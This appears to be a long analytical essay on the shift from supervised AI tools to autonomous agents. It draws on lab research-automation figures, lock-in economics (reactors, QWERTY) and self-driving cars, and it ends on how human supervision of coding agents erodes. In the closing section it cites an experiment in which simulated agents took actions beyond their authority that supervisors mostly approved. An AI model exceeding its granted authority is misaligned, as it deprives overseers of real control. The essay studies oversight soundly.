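AI companies face the choice between tools and agents in their own laboratories, and they are moving quickly towards agents. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the work was still under human supervision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, passes on an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

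OpenAI reports similar movement. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 times as much agent running time doesn't imply 3.1 times as much scientific progress, and that the company's computing power grew over the same period.

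The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), shows how uneven the gains are. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference, which means running a finished model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of agent computing in a day. A company that pays this much for systems that fail this often must find the successes very valuable, or expect the failures to become rarer.

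The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

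Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that researchers' work would have to speed up about tenfold to double the pace of AI progress. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so Cotra reasons that if compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the increase needed in methods, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey of the company's staff to be weak evidence, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

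A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with Amdahl's law. If research ran strictly in sequence, it could speed up tenfold only if the parts that people still did at their old speed had taken up no more than a tenth of the original time. Thomas Kwa of METR has applied the same reasoning to coding. If other work takes half of a researcher's time and is a strict bottleneck, no improvement in coding can more than double output. So either AI now speeds up much more than coding, including a good deal of the judging and checking, or the tenfold figure is too high.

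These figures don't show that agents were inevitable. They come from companies that have the best models, large computing budgets and staff who know in detail how the systems fail. Few businesses are better placed to profit from agents or have rivals so close behind. There is also no company with equally good models that kept to supervised tools to compare them with.

The figures show that agents are worth using for work with clear criteria for success, though the inference code is an exception. The evidence is weaker for open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and in their first tests expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers written by leading agents. Demand will therefore probably end the tool stage early in much of software, but later, if at all, in work where buyers can't easily tell a good result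 from a bad one.

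## When do early technology choices lock in?

Agents are spreading fastest in software, so software companies are making many of the early choices about how to build and supervise them. Since the 1980s, economists have studied when early technology choices become permanent, and they still disagree about how often a worse technology wins.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The standard model comes from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier working paper, works through the mechanics. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, can both replace an obsolete one. People's old equipment wears out at different times, so they choose one by one, in random order, and each must keep the technology they choose. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer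 A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B.

They also care about what earlier arrivals chose, because a technology often improves with use or becomes more useful as others adopt it. A person's payoff from a technology is therefore

payoff = natural value + r × number of earlier adopters

where r is the benefit from each past adoption. Suppose R-types value A at 10 and B at 8, S-types value them the other way round, and r is 0.5. The first person to arrive takes their favourite. If A then pulls ahead, an S-type compares 8 + 0.5n(A) with 10 + 0.5n(B), where n counts earlier adopters, and abandons B once A's lead is more than four. (At a lead of exactly four the payoffs are equal, and we can assume people follow their own taste.) Once A leads by five, both types choose it. Every new adopter widens the lead, and B never gets another one. The same happens in reverse if B gets five ahead.

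Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. It takes an average of 5² = 25 arrivals for the lead to reach five in either direction. In one market out of 16, the first five people are all of the same type and the race ends there. Even somebody who knew everyone's tastes couldn't say in advance which technology would win.

The lead needed for lock-in depends on how strong the returns are compared with the difference in taste. If each adoption adds 1, a lead of three is enough, which takes nine adopters on average. If each adds only 0.1, the lead has to reach 21, which takes an average of 441 adopters.

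If A begins x adopters ahead in the original example, its chance of winning is (5 + x)/10. An outside customer who buys three units of A before the market opens therefore raises that chance from 50% to 80%, and one who buys five raises it to 100%.

Without increasing returns, neither technology locks in. If past adoptions add no benefit, R-types always choose A, S-types always choose B, and each technology's share approaches one half. If each adoption instead reduces a technology's benefit by 0.5, as when hydroelectric dams use up the best sites, people move away from whichever technology is ahead. Neither technology ever leads by more than five adopters, and the shares again approach one half. Both technologies can also survive if returns rise and then level off. If the benefit in the example stopped growing after four adopters, it could never outweigh the difference in taste.

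Arthur concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies may have little effect once a market has locked in. When A leads by five, a payment of slightly more than 0.5 would persuade the next S-type to choose B, and either technology could win again. After another hundred people have chosen A, the payment would have to be more than 50, and one such sale would barely reduce A's lead.

### How submarines shaped nuclear power

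In nuclear power, the outside customer was the US Navy. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) uses Arthur's model to explain why light-water reactors dominate the market even though Cowan considered other designs better.

A reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat and usually a moderator to slow neutrons so they split more atoms. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a history of Britain's reactor choices, explains why this suited submarines. Water absorbs some neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium and a fairly small core. The navy had enriched uranium and wanted a small reactor. A power station on land has room for a larger core, and a compact one is more likely to overheat dangerously if cooling fails.

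The first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. President Eisenhower had already committed the United States to civilian nuclear power, and adapting the navy's reactor was the quickest way to deliver it. The Shippingport power station opened in 1957 and was completely uneconomic. According to Cowan, the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted to do more research before building it. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more.

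Westinghouse and General Electric then sold light-water power stations at fixed prices and bore any unforeseen costs themselves. In 1963 General Electric promised electricity from its Oyster Creek plant at 60% less than the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. In 1968 the average reactor ordered was to produce 926 megawatts, while the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200. European and American buyers each took the other's orders as a sign that the technology was good.

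The evidence that light water was inferior is respectable but not decisive. Cowan found that heavy-water reactors, which use water containing a heavier form of hydrogen, had performed better up to 1987. But the figures don't control for differences in regulation, and averaging them by country makes light water look much better, though still not as good as heavy water. The best design would also have been hard to identify at the start. In a 1954 summary of cost studies, the estimates were 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour for one light-water design and 10.3 for a sodium-graphite design, with a warning that even this gap might be within the margin of uncertainty.

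In the 1960s Britain chose its own gas-cooled reactor over the American design, a decision critics have called one of the worst a British government ever made. Cowan notes, however, that by the mid-1980s these reactors were looking more reliable than other types. Neither judgment is strong evidence of what gas cooling could have become, because a country that builds its own design gives up the benefit of other countries' experience. Arthur's model would predict this disadvantage whether or not the less widely adopted technology was better.

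Light-water reactors have also had decades to improve. World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026) reports that the world's reactors, of all types, produced 83.7% of their maximum possible output in 2025. A perfectly reliable design could therefore produce only about a fifth more electricity from the same capacity, though it might still be cheaper or safer.

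Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by a further 4%. If the savings from learning shrank that quickly, they probably weren't enough on their own to exclude the other designs. The navy's purchases, the fixed-price contracts and buyers' confidence in one another's judgement seem to explain much of the lock-in.

### Was QWERTY a mistake?

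The most famous case of supposed lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 partly to stop the typing bars of an early typewriter from jamming. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the layout a standard example of path dependence. As Puffert recounts the argument, typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Jamming soon stopped being a problem, but the layout stayed. Some experiments found August Dvorak's keyboard of the 1930s to be much faster, but few typists ever adopted it.

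The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined those experiments and found them dubious. They cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most, and other evidence that retraining typists would never recover its cost. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates an advantage of about 10%, still far below the 35% that Arthur had relayed in 1983.

Puffert, who sides more with David, accepts that switching keyboards isn't worthwhile but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of typing schools. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts but didn't show that any did. So QWERTY may well have won by accident, even if people are right to keep it.

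Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. The earlier example of a firm choosing between two designs for its coding agents can illustrate all three.

| Degree | What happens | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | History decides the outcome, but no alternative would have been better | Both designs are equally good, and the firm keeps the one it tried first |
| Second | An alternative would have been better, but nobody could foresee this, or changing now costs more than it gains | The other design would add 6, and switching costs 8 |
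| Third | People could move to something better for less than the improvement is worth, and don't | The other design would add 6, and switching costs 5 |

Liebowitz and Margolis count only the last of these, remediable inefficiency, as a market failure, and they argue that nobody has demonstrated a case of it. Their reason is that somebody could make money by fixing such an inefficiency.

In another of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while technology B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. Everyone chooses A, because it is always worth at least 10 and B, with no adopters, is still worth only 4. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if the same people had chosen it instead.

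If a company owned B, it could pay the first adopter 6 to choose B, the next 5.7, and so on until B caught up after 20 adopters, at a total cost of 63. Once B had 90 users, it would be worth 31 to the next customer, who would get only 10 from the still unused A. The company could charge that customer up to 21, so it would soon recover its money.

This is a good argument when somebody owns the better technology, knows it is better, and can afford early losses. In nuclear power, the companies that could absorb early losses were selling light-water reactors. Their fixed-price contracts worked much like the subsidies in the example, but they helped the technology that was already ahead.

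Britain's coal wagons are a harder case for Liebowitz and Margolis. British railways kept using small, outdated wagons until after the Second World War. The historian Peter Scott estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24%. But mines and other businesses owned many of the wagons, and regulation required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The railways also stood to save little until they had replaced most of the fleet. Van Vleck argued that the small wagons suited small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries.

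Whether this was remediable depends on the cost of changing the rules, which Scott didn't estimate. That points to a weakness in the three degrees. The third category was always likely to be small, because whatever prevents people from reaching a better outcome can usually be counted as a cost of reaching it. Liebowitz and Margolis rightly ask whether a choice already made should be changed now. But when a choice is still open, a large loss that nobody can undo later is a reason for care, even if economists would classify it as second-degree.

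### QWERTY in the laboratory

Historical cases are hard to settle because nobody can rerun them with a different start. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan instead ran repeated trials with volunteers in "The Quest for QWERTY" (2009). According to a summary by Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), 80 participants played in groups of four for 15 periods at a time. For the first five periods they could join only one platform, usually the worse of two. The other then opened, and they chose between the two in each remaining period.

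No group got stuck on the worse platform in the paper's sixty rounds of competition. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes that count and suggests abandoning the whole theory. Groups recovered most slowly when the better platform arrived second and cost more to join, but even then it had 90% of the market after four periods. In a follow-up, *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011), markets again moved to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality.

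The payoffs made it easy to leave the worse platform. Each group had four players, two of each type. Like buyers and sellers, they did best when they met the other type and avoided competition from their own. In one version, after paying the fee, each player earned 9 points per period if everybody used the better platform and 7 if everybody used the worse one. A player who moved to the better platform alone got only 1. But if one player of each type moved, both still got 7, and the two left behind fell to 5. Two players could therefore start the move together without losing points. They had nothing to relearn or replace, and they could try again in the next period if the move failed.

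Bozzo (2009) objects that the experiment wasn't a test of Arthur's model. Payoffs didn't grow with the total number of past adoptions, and the same four people chose every time, so there was no random order of arrival. Bozzo illustrates the payoffs with a graphic designer who would gain when more accountants used a Mac but not when more graphic designers did. Such payoffs leave out much of what makes a technology improve with use, such as designers sharing what they learn.

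Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with students in Norway and got the same result. They then raised the payoff a player received for being on the worse platform with both players of the other type but without the other player of their own type. The group still did best when everyone joined the better platform, but in the version where the worse platform came first and cost more, the better platform's share fell from 60 to 65% at the start to below 30% in the last ten periods.

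Giving the worse platform a head start also lowered the chance that a player would choose the better one by around 10 percentage points. But these groups didn't lock in to the worse platform. Players changed their choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. So people can fail to coordinate on something better, and a head start can make this more likely, but laboratory experiments haven't yet produced lock-in like QWERTY's. An experiment with a real cost of leaving would be more informative. Ballard and Boosey, in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, model two players searching for compatible platforms and predict more switching when switching costs are lower.

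### How lock-in ends

Lock-in rarely ends just because equipment wears out. A railway replaces its track and wheels at different times, and each new part has to fit the old ones. Lock-in ends more often when somebody becomes able to change everything at once. Britain replaced its small coal wagons after it nationalised both the railways and the mines. North America had six widely used railway gauges by the 1870s, and moved quickly to one standard as long-distance traffic grew and railways merged or cooperated. Spain still has its own gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

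A shock can also break lock-in. Farmers who rely on chemical pesticides make it hard for their neighbours to use predatory insects instead, because the chemicals drift and kill the insects. New pests or resistance to the chemicals have sometimes disrupted this reliance on pesticides.

Converters offer a way out of lock-in that doesn't require everyone to switch at the same time. Early electricity companies supplied either direct or alternating current, and equipment made for one generally didn't work with the other. The rotary converter, which turned one kind of current into the other, let alternating-current power stations supply existing direct-current networks. Paul David and Julie Bunn, who studied this history in 1988, called such devices gateway technologies.

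In Arthur's model, a perfect converter would end lock-in. Every past adoption would benefit users of both technologies equally, so everyone could go back to their favourite. An imperfect converter can also work if it arrives early. If users of each technology get half the benefit of adoptions of the other, the lead needed for lock-in rises from five to nine, so a market where A is only five ahead opens up again. If A is already 105 ahead, the converter would have to pass on at least 96% of the benefit to reopen the market. Converters can also prolong the use of an old technology, since its users no longer have to switch.

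Growth can also make it possible to escape lock-in, because new users may come to outnumber old ones. Suppose A has 100 users and 1,000 newcomers are about to choose between A and B. If the newcomers care about one another's choices and all expect the others to choose B, each does much better by choosing B too. But if they all expect the others to choose A, they will choose A. Growth therefore doesn't necessarily make a change likely. People who learned to type on computers vastly outnumber those who learned on typewriters, but most of them still learned QWERTY because they started a few at a time, on keyboards that already used it.

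### Four questions to ask about AI

*Are there increasing returns?* A shared protocol for connecting agents to other software has increasing returns, because each program that supports it makes it more useful to the next developer. A shop's rule that a manager must approve large refunds mostly doesn't, because the shop gains little when other shops adopt the same rule. Different businesses can therefore keep different rules and change them separately.

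*Are switching costs high?* Coding agents may be lowering them in software, since they are good at rewriting programs to work with a different model. But they can't amend a liability law or quickly restore a skill that a hospital's staff has lost. The same agent could therefore be much harder to replace in one workplace than in another.

Lock-in does little harm if no better option was available. This is hard to judge for AI, as it is for reactors, because a design that gets a tenth of the investment will probably do worse in tests, however good it might have become with equal funding. Keeping a few alternatives in serious use would provide good evidence, but any single company may be unwilling to pay for that.

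Delaying a choice of technology helps only if people learn which option is better in the meantime. If they can learn that only through years of wide use, it makes more sense to pay for converters between the competing technologies and keep switching easy than to wait.

Software companies may play the same role for AI agents that the navy played for nuclear reactors, as a rich early customer with unusual needs. Their automated tests catch many errors, and they can usually restore the previous version of a program. An agent design that depends on both could have a long lead in investment and experience by the time it reaches hospitals, which often can't test a treatment decision automatically or undo it afterwards. Nobody knows yet whether a different design would suit hospitals better, but trying several agents to find out would cost far less than building several reactors.

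## What did self-driving cars show about moving through supervised stages?

Self-driving cars are the closest historical comparison for AI agents, because two companies took different routes to the same goal. Waymo, which began in 2009 as a Google project, tested supervised driving with its employees and decided not to sell it. Tesla sold supervised driving and began removing the human supervisor years later.

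SAE International, an engineering association, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no driver, but only in certain places or conditions. A Level 2 car doesn't quite fit the definition of a supervised tool, since it steers without waiting for approval and the driver has to notice and correct mistakes as they happen.

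### Google's test on its own employees

Around 2012 Google thought a car that drove itself on highways would be a quick way to get a product on the market. In 2013 it lent the technology to a handful of employees with long highway commutes. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* reports that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to keep their eyes on the road. Google would film them and take the car away if they broke the rules. Google later changed its plan, and Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* reports the explanation that John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, later gave.

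The employees texted, put on makeup and used laptops. Business Insider reports that one fell asleep at around 55 miles per hour, and Google ended the project after a few weeks. Krafcik said drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". A driver who looks up at an alarm has to work out where the other cars are and what they are doing. That might take five seconds, and at 55 miles per hour the car travels about 400 feet in that time.

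The trial was small and had no comparison group, and Waymo described it publicly only after committing to driverless cars. But the employees knew that Google was filming them and could take the car back, which gave them more reason to pay attention than customers would have had. CleanTechnica (2017) describes the system as Level 3, although the rule about watching the road at all times belongs to Level 2. The car needed constant supervision, but the employees behaved as if it would warn them in time to take over.

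Tesla later had a similar problem on a much larger scale. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) raised concerns that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla responded with a software update that added more warnings.

Google's trial is a good example of a supervised stage that preserved options. The company learned something unexpected and could easily act on it because no customers had paid for the product. CleanTechnica adds that liability was another reason for dropping it, so the videos may not have been the only reason. Waymo still used supervision, with trained safety drivers in its test cars for years, but it owned the cars and paid the drivers to stay attentive.

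### Where the two companies stand in late 2026

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it was operating in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) puts the current pace at about 50 million a quarter.

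Tesla started its Robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with employees in the cars as safety monitors. Chief executive Elon Musk announced rides without monitors in January 2026, and Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that unsupervised rides began in Dallas and Houston in April. Bonk (2026) reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be driverless only in August.

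James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla's Robotaxi fleet had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and over a million by 3 September. The total was close to two million by the end of September, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Waymo drives that far about every four days.

Customers who use Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), must still supervise it. Tesla's head of AI expects unsupervised driving to reach customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Tesla has repeatedly missed such dates.

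People still help Waymo's cars too. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses California Public Utilities Commission figures for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles. Waymo has therefore replaced a person who watches one car continuously with people who help when a car gets stuck.

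### How safe are the driverless cars?

Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways and adjusting for the areas where its cars drive most. An average human driver covering the same 271.3 million miles would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo had three, or 95% fewer. The table gives the rate per million miles of crashes in which anyone reported an injury.

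| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies fairly little between cities, so the size of its advantage depends mostly on how often human drivers crash in each city. The human injury rates include an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. The human serious-injury rates don't include this correction, which probably makes Waymo's advantage on serious injuries look smaller than it is.

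This is Waymo's own analysis, but it relies on federally required crash reports that other researchers can check. An earlier Waymo study, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The figure is now 93%, based on almost five times as many miles.

California's regulator counts any contact, however minor, as a collision. By that measure, Waymo had 201 collisions in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, but there is no comparable figure for human drivers.

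Tesla's driverless record is too short for a similar comparison. If a fleet drives n miles without a serious crash, its true crash rate is below about 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. Even two million miles without a serious crash would rule out only rates above 1.5 per million miles, about nine times the human rate of 0.17 in Austin. A fleet would need to drive about 18 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was better than human drivers there. Waymo has driven 21 million miles in Austin without a serious-injury crash.

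None of these figures compares driverless cars with human-supervised cars on the same roads, which would be the most useful comparison for deciding whether a supervised stage is worth having.

### What Tesla fixed when it sold the cars

According to Stocktwits, Tesla sold the FSD package for up to $15,000 with the expectation that the car's hardware would eventually support full autonomy. On an earlier earnings call transcribed by AlphaStreet, Musk said millions of cars already on the road would become fully self-driving with a software update.

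In April 2026, Musk acknowledged that Teslas with Hardware 3, the computers and cameras installed from early 2019 to early 2023, can't drive unsupervised, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). There are about four million of these cars. Musk's main explanation was that Hardware 3 has an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, so it reads stored data an eighth as fast.

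Memory bandwidth limits how large a neural network the car can run. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) estimates Hardware 3's real bandwidth at about 28 gigabytes per second. If the network processes the camera images 20 times a second and reads all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory each time, it could take up at most 1.4 gigabytes. The newer computer reads 224 gigabytes per second, which would allow 11.2 gigabytes.

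On 3 December Musk told shareholders that the gap should have been only threefold, and blamed an apparent fault in a part of the chip that another company had designed. Tesla had previously said that self-driving needed more computing power than it had expected. It isn't clear that Hardware 3 would have been good enough without the fault.

An upgrade requires a new computer and new cameras, and Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla would have to set up "micro factories" in major cities to install them. Tesla has also offered discounts to owners who trade in their cars. If a million owners were entitled to an upgrade that cost Tesla $1,000 each (both numbers are invented), Tesla would spend $1 billion, more than its third-quarter profit of $787 million. In October, shareholders asked when owners would learn whether they could upgrade for free, and Tesla skipped the question.

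Tesla chose the hardware before it knew what driverless cars would need, and each sale made that choice more expensive to change. Waymo could make the same mistake with its own fleet, but it could replace the cars without compensating millions of owners.

Tesla's newer cars have better computers than Hardware 3, but its reliance on cameras may be a more lasting result of starting with supervised cars. Waymo's cars also carry lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Cameras alone were cheap enough to put in every Tesla, and adding lidar now would suggest that the cars already sold lack something they need. But Musk has long argued that cameras are sufficient because people drive with their eyes, so Tesla might have made the same choice even if it had never sold a supervised car.

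### What Tesla gained in return

By October 2025 Tesla's customers had driven more than six billion miles with supervised FSD, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). That is about 22 times the driverless miles Waymo had reached eight months later. Tesla's customers drive on many more roads than Waymo serves, and they supply the cars and the supervision.

As with reviewed code, though, supervision hides what would have happened without it. When a driver brakes, Tesla can't observe whether the car would have stopped by itself, and a collision that the driver prevents never enters the crash statistics. Despite its huge lead in supervised miles, Tesla still has a far smaller driverless service than Waymo, although its Robotaxi mileage is growing quickly.

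The supervised product has also been a commercial success. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, and over three quarters of its new cars in North America came with one. The company partly credits subscriptions for better profit margins on its cars. Waymo earns money only when its cars carry passengers, and Hubbard found that nearly half their miles in California were driven without passengers. A company without Alphabet's funding might not have been able to wait as long as Waymo did.

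### Cruise and the withdrawal of autonomy

Authorities have at least once withdrawn a self-driving company's permission to run cars without a driver. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

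Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver. Within days it stopped its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis and moved the work to driver assistance, citing cost and growing competition.

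In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to allow agents, the case for waiting depended heavily on the government's chance of successfully withdrawing unsafe ones. Withdrawal was quick and effective for Cruise, which needed a permit and had a fleet of under a thousand cars, and whose passengers could take another taxi. But California withdrew permission only from Cruise, and Waymo kept operating in San Francisco throughout. Withdrawing Waymo's permission would now be much more disruptive, since it completed 1.5 million rides in the state in September 2026 alone.

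Waymo's pause in 2026 was milder. It stopped freeway driving for more than two months, resuming in late July, but kept operating on other roads. Waymo averaged about 9% fewer weekly rides in California in July and August than in June, then set a record in September. A company has less reason to delay withdrawing autonomy when it can do so for only part of a job.

Some designs make a return to supervision harder. Tesla's Cybercab, which began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September, has no steering wheel or pedals for a safety driver to use. NHTSA has sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the car meets federal safety standards.

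### How much of this applies to AI agents?

Waymo's lead does not prove that skipping a supervised product is faster. Waymo took 11 years to get from its first project to a public driverless service, while Tesla took just over ten from the release of Autopilot in 2015. Tesla started later, when better machine learning was available, and the two companies differed in sensors, funding and who owned the cars. Cruise closed after taking the same route as Waymo, building a driverless fleet without first selling its system to car owners.

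Some evidence also suggests that the order makes little difference. Waymo and Tesla now both run fleets of driverless taxis that people order with an app. The remaining differences are mostly in what each company did along the way, such as Tesla putting millions of supervised cars on the road.

Driving is a narrow task with unusually good records. Researchers could estimate how often people crash from police reports and mileage figures, and governments could already issue permits and recall dangerous cars. For most of the work that software agents do, nobody knows how often people make serious mistakes, so it would be hard to prove that even an excellent agent was safer than the person it replaced.

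Google's findings about attention apply best to people who watch an agent work and must stop it before it does harm. Someone reviewing a proposed fix to an online shop's code can take an hour, and nothing happens in the meantime. That reviewer may still get careless, but doesn't have to understand a dangerous situation in seconds.

The Hardware 3 problem applies less directly to agents. Most agents run in data centres, where a developer can replace the model without changing customers' hardware. The equivalent of four million outdated cars would have to be something customers own and can't easily change, such as software they have written around one agent's limitations.

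## How does supervision change as people use agents?

Google employees stopped watching the road within weeks of getting a car that mostly drove itself. This kind of change is easier to study with coding agents, because developers can record each time a user approves an action, rejects a plan or interrupts the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most detailed public figures.

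### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic counted any AI system with tools for taking actions as an agent, and used two sources of data. Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, provides complete sessions but covers little except software. The public API, which other companies use to build on Claude, covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link their requests into sessions. It therefore analysed about a million separate API tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending an email.

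At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

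The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest turns got longer. The duration exceeded by one turn in 1,000 rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests the decline came from the number of users doubling by mid-February and from people going back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

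On the API, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex, where approving every step is less practical. Agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, made 80% of the calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in the sample.

Claude produced these API ratings. When Anthropic checked some by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Some customers may review the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

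### Is supervision eroding or changing form?

The rise in automatic approval could mean that people stop checking agents once they get used to them. Anthropic favours another explanation, that users move from approving each action beforehand to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would also explain why interruptions rise, since someone who approves every step can refuse the next one and has little need to interrupt.

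Interruptions are still rare compared with the approvals they would have to replace. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns and that each prompt sets off around ten actions. Interrupting 9% of turns therefore works out to about one interruption every 110 actions. If each turn independently had a 9% chance of being interrupted, 69% of four-turn sessions would have no interruptions. Users could interrupt this rarely because they are watching closely and the agent is working well, or because they are missing a bad agent's mistakes.

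The reasons people interrupt are also inconclusive. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

But approving each action may never have been much of a check. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. If many approvals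 are this careless, the rise in automatic approval reduces oversight less than it seems to.

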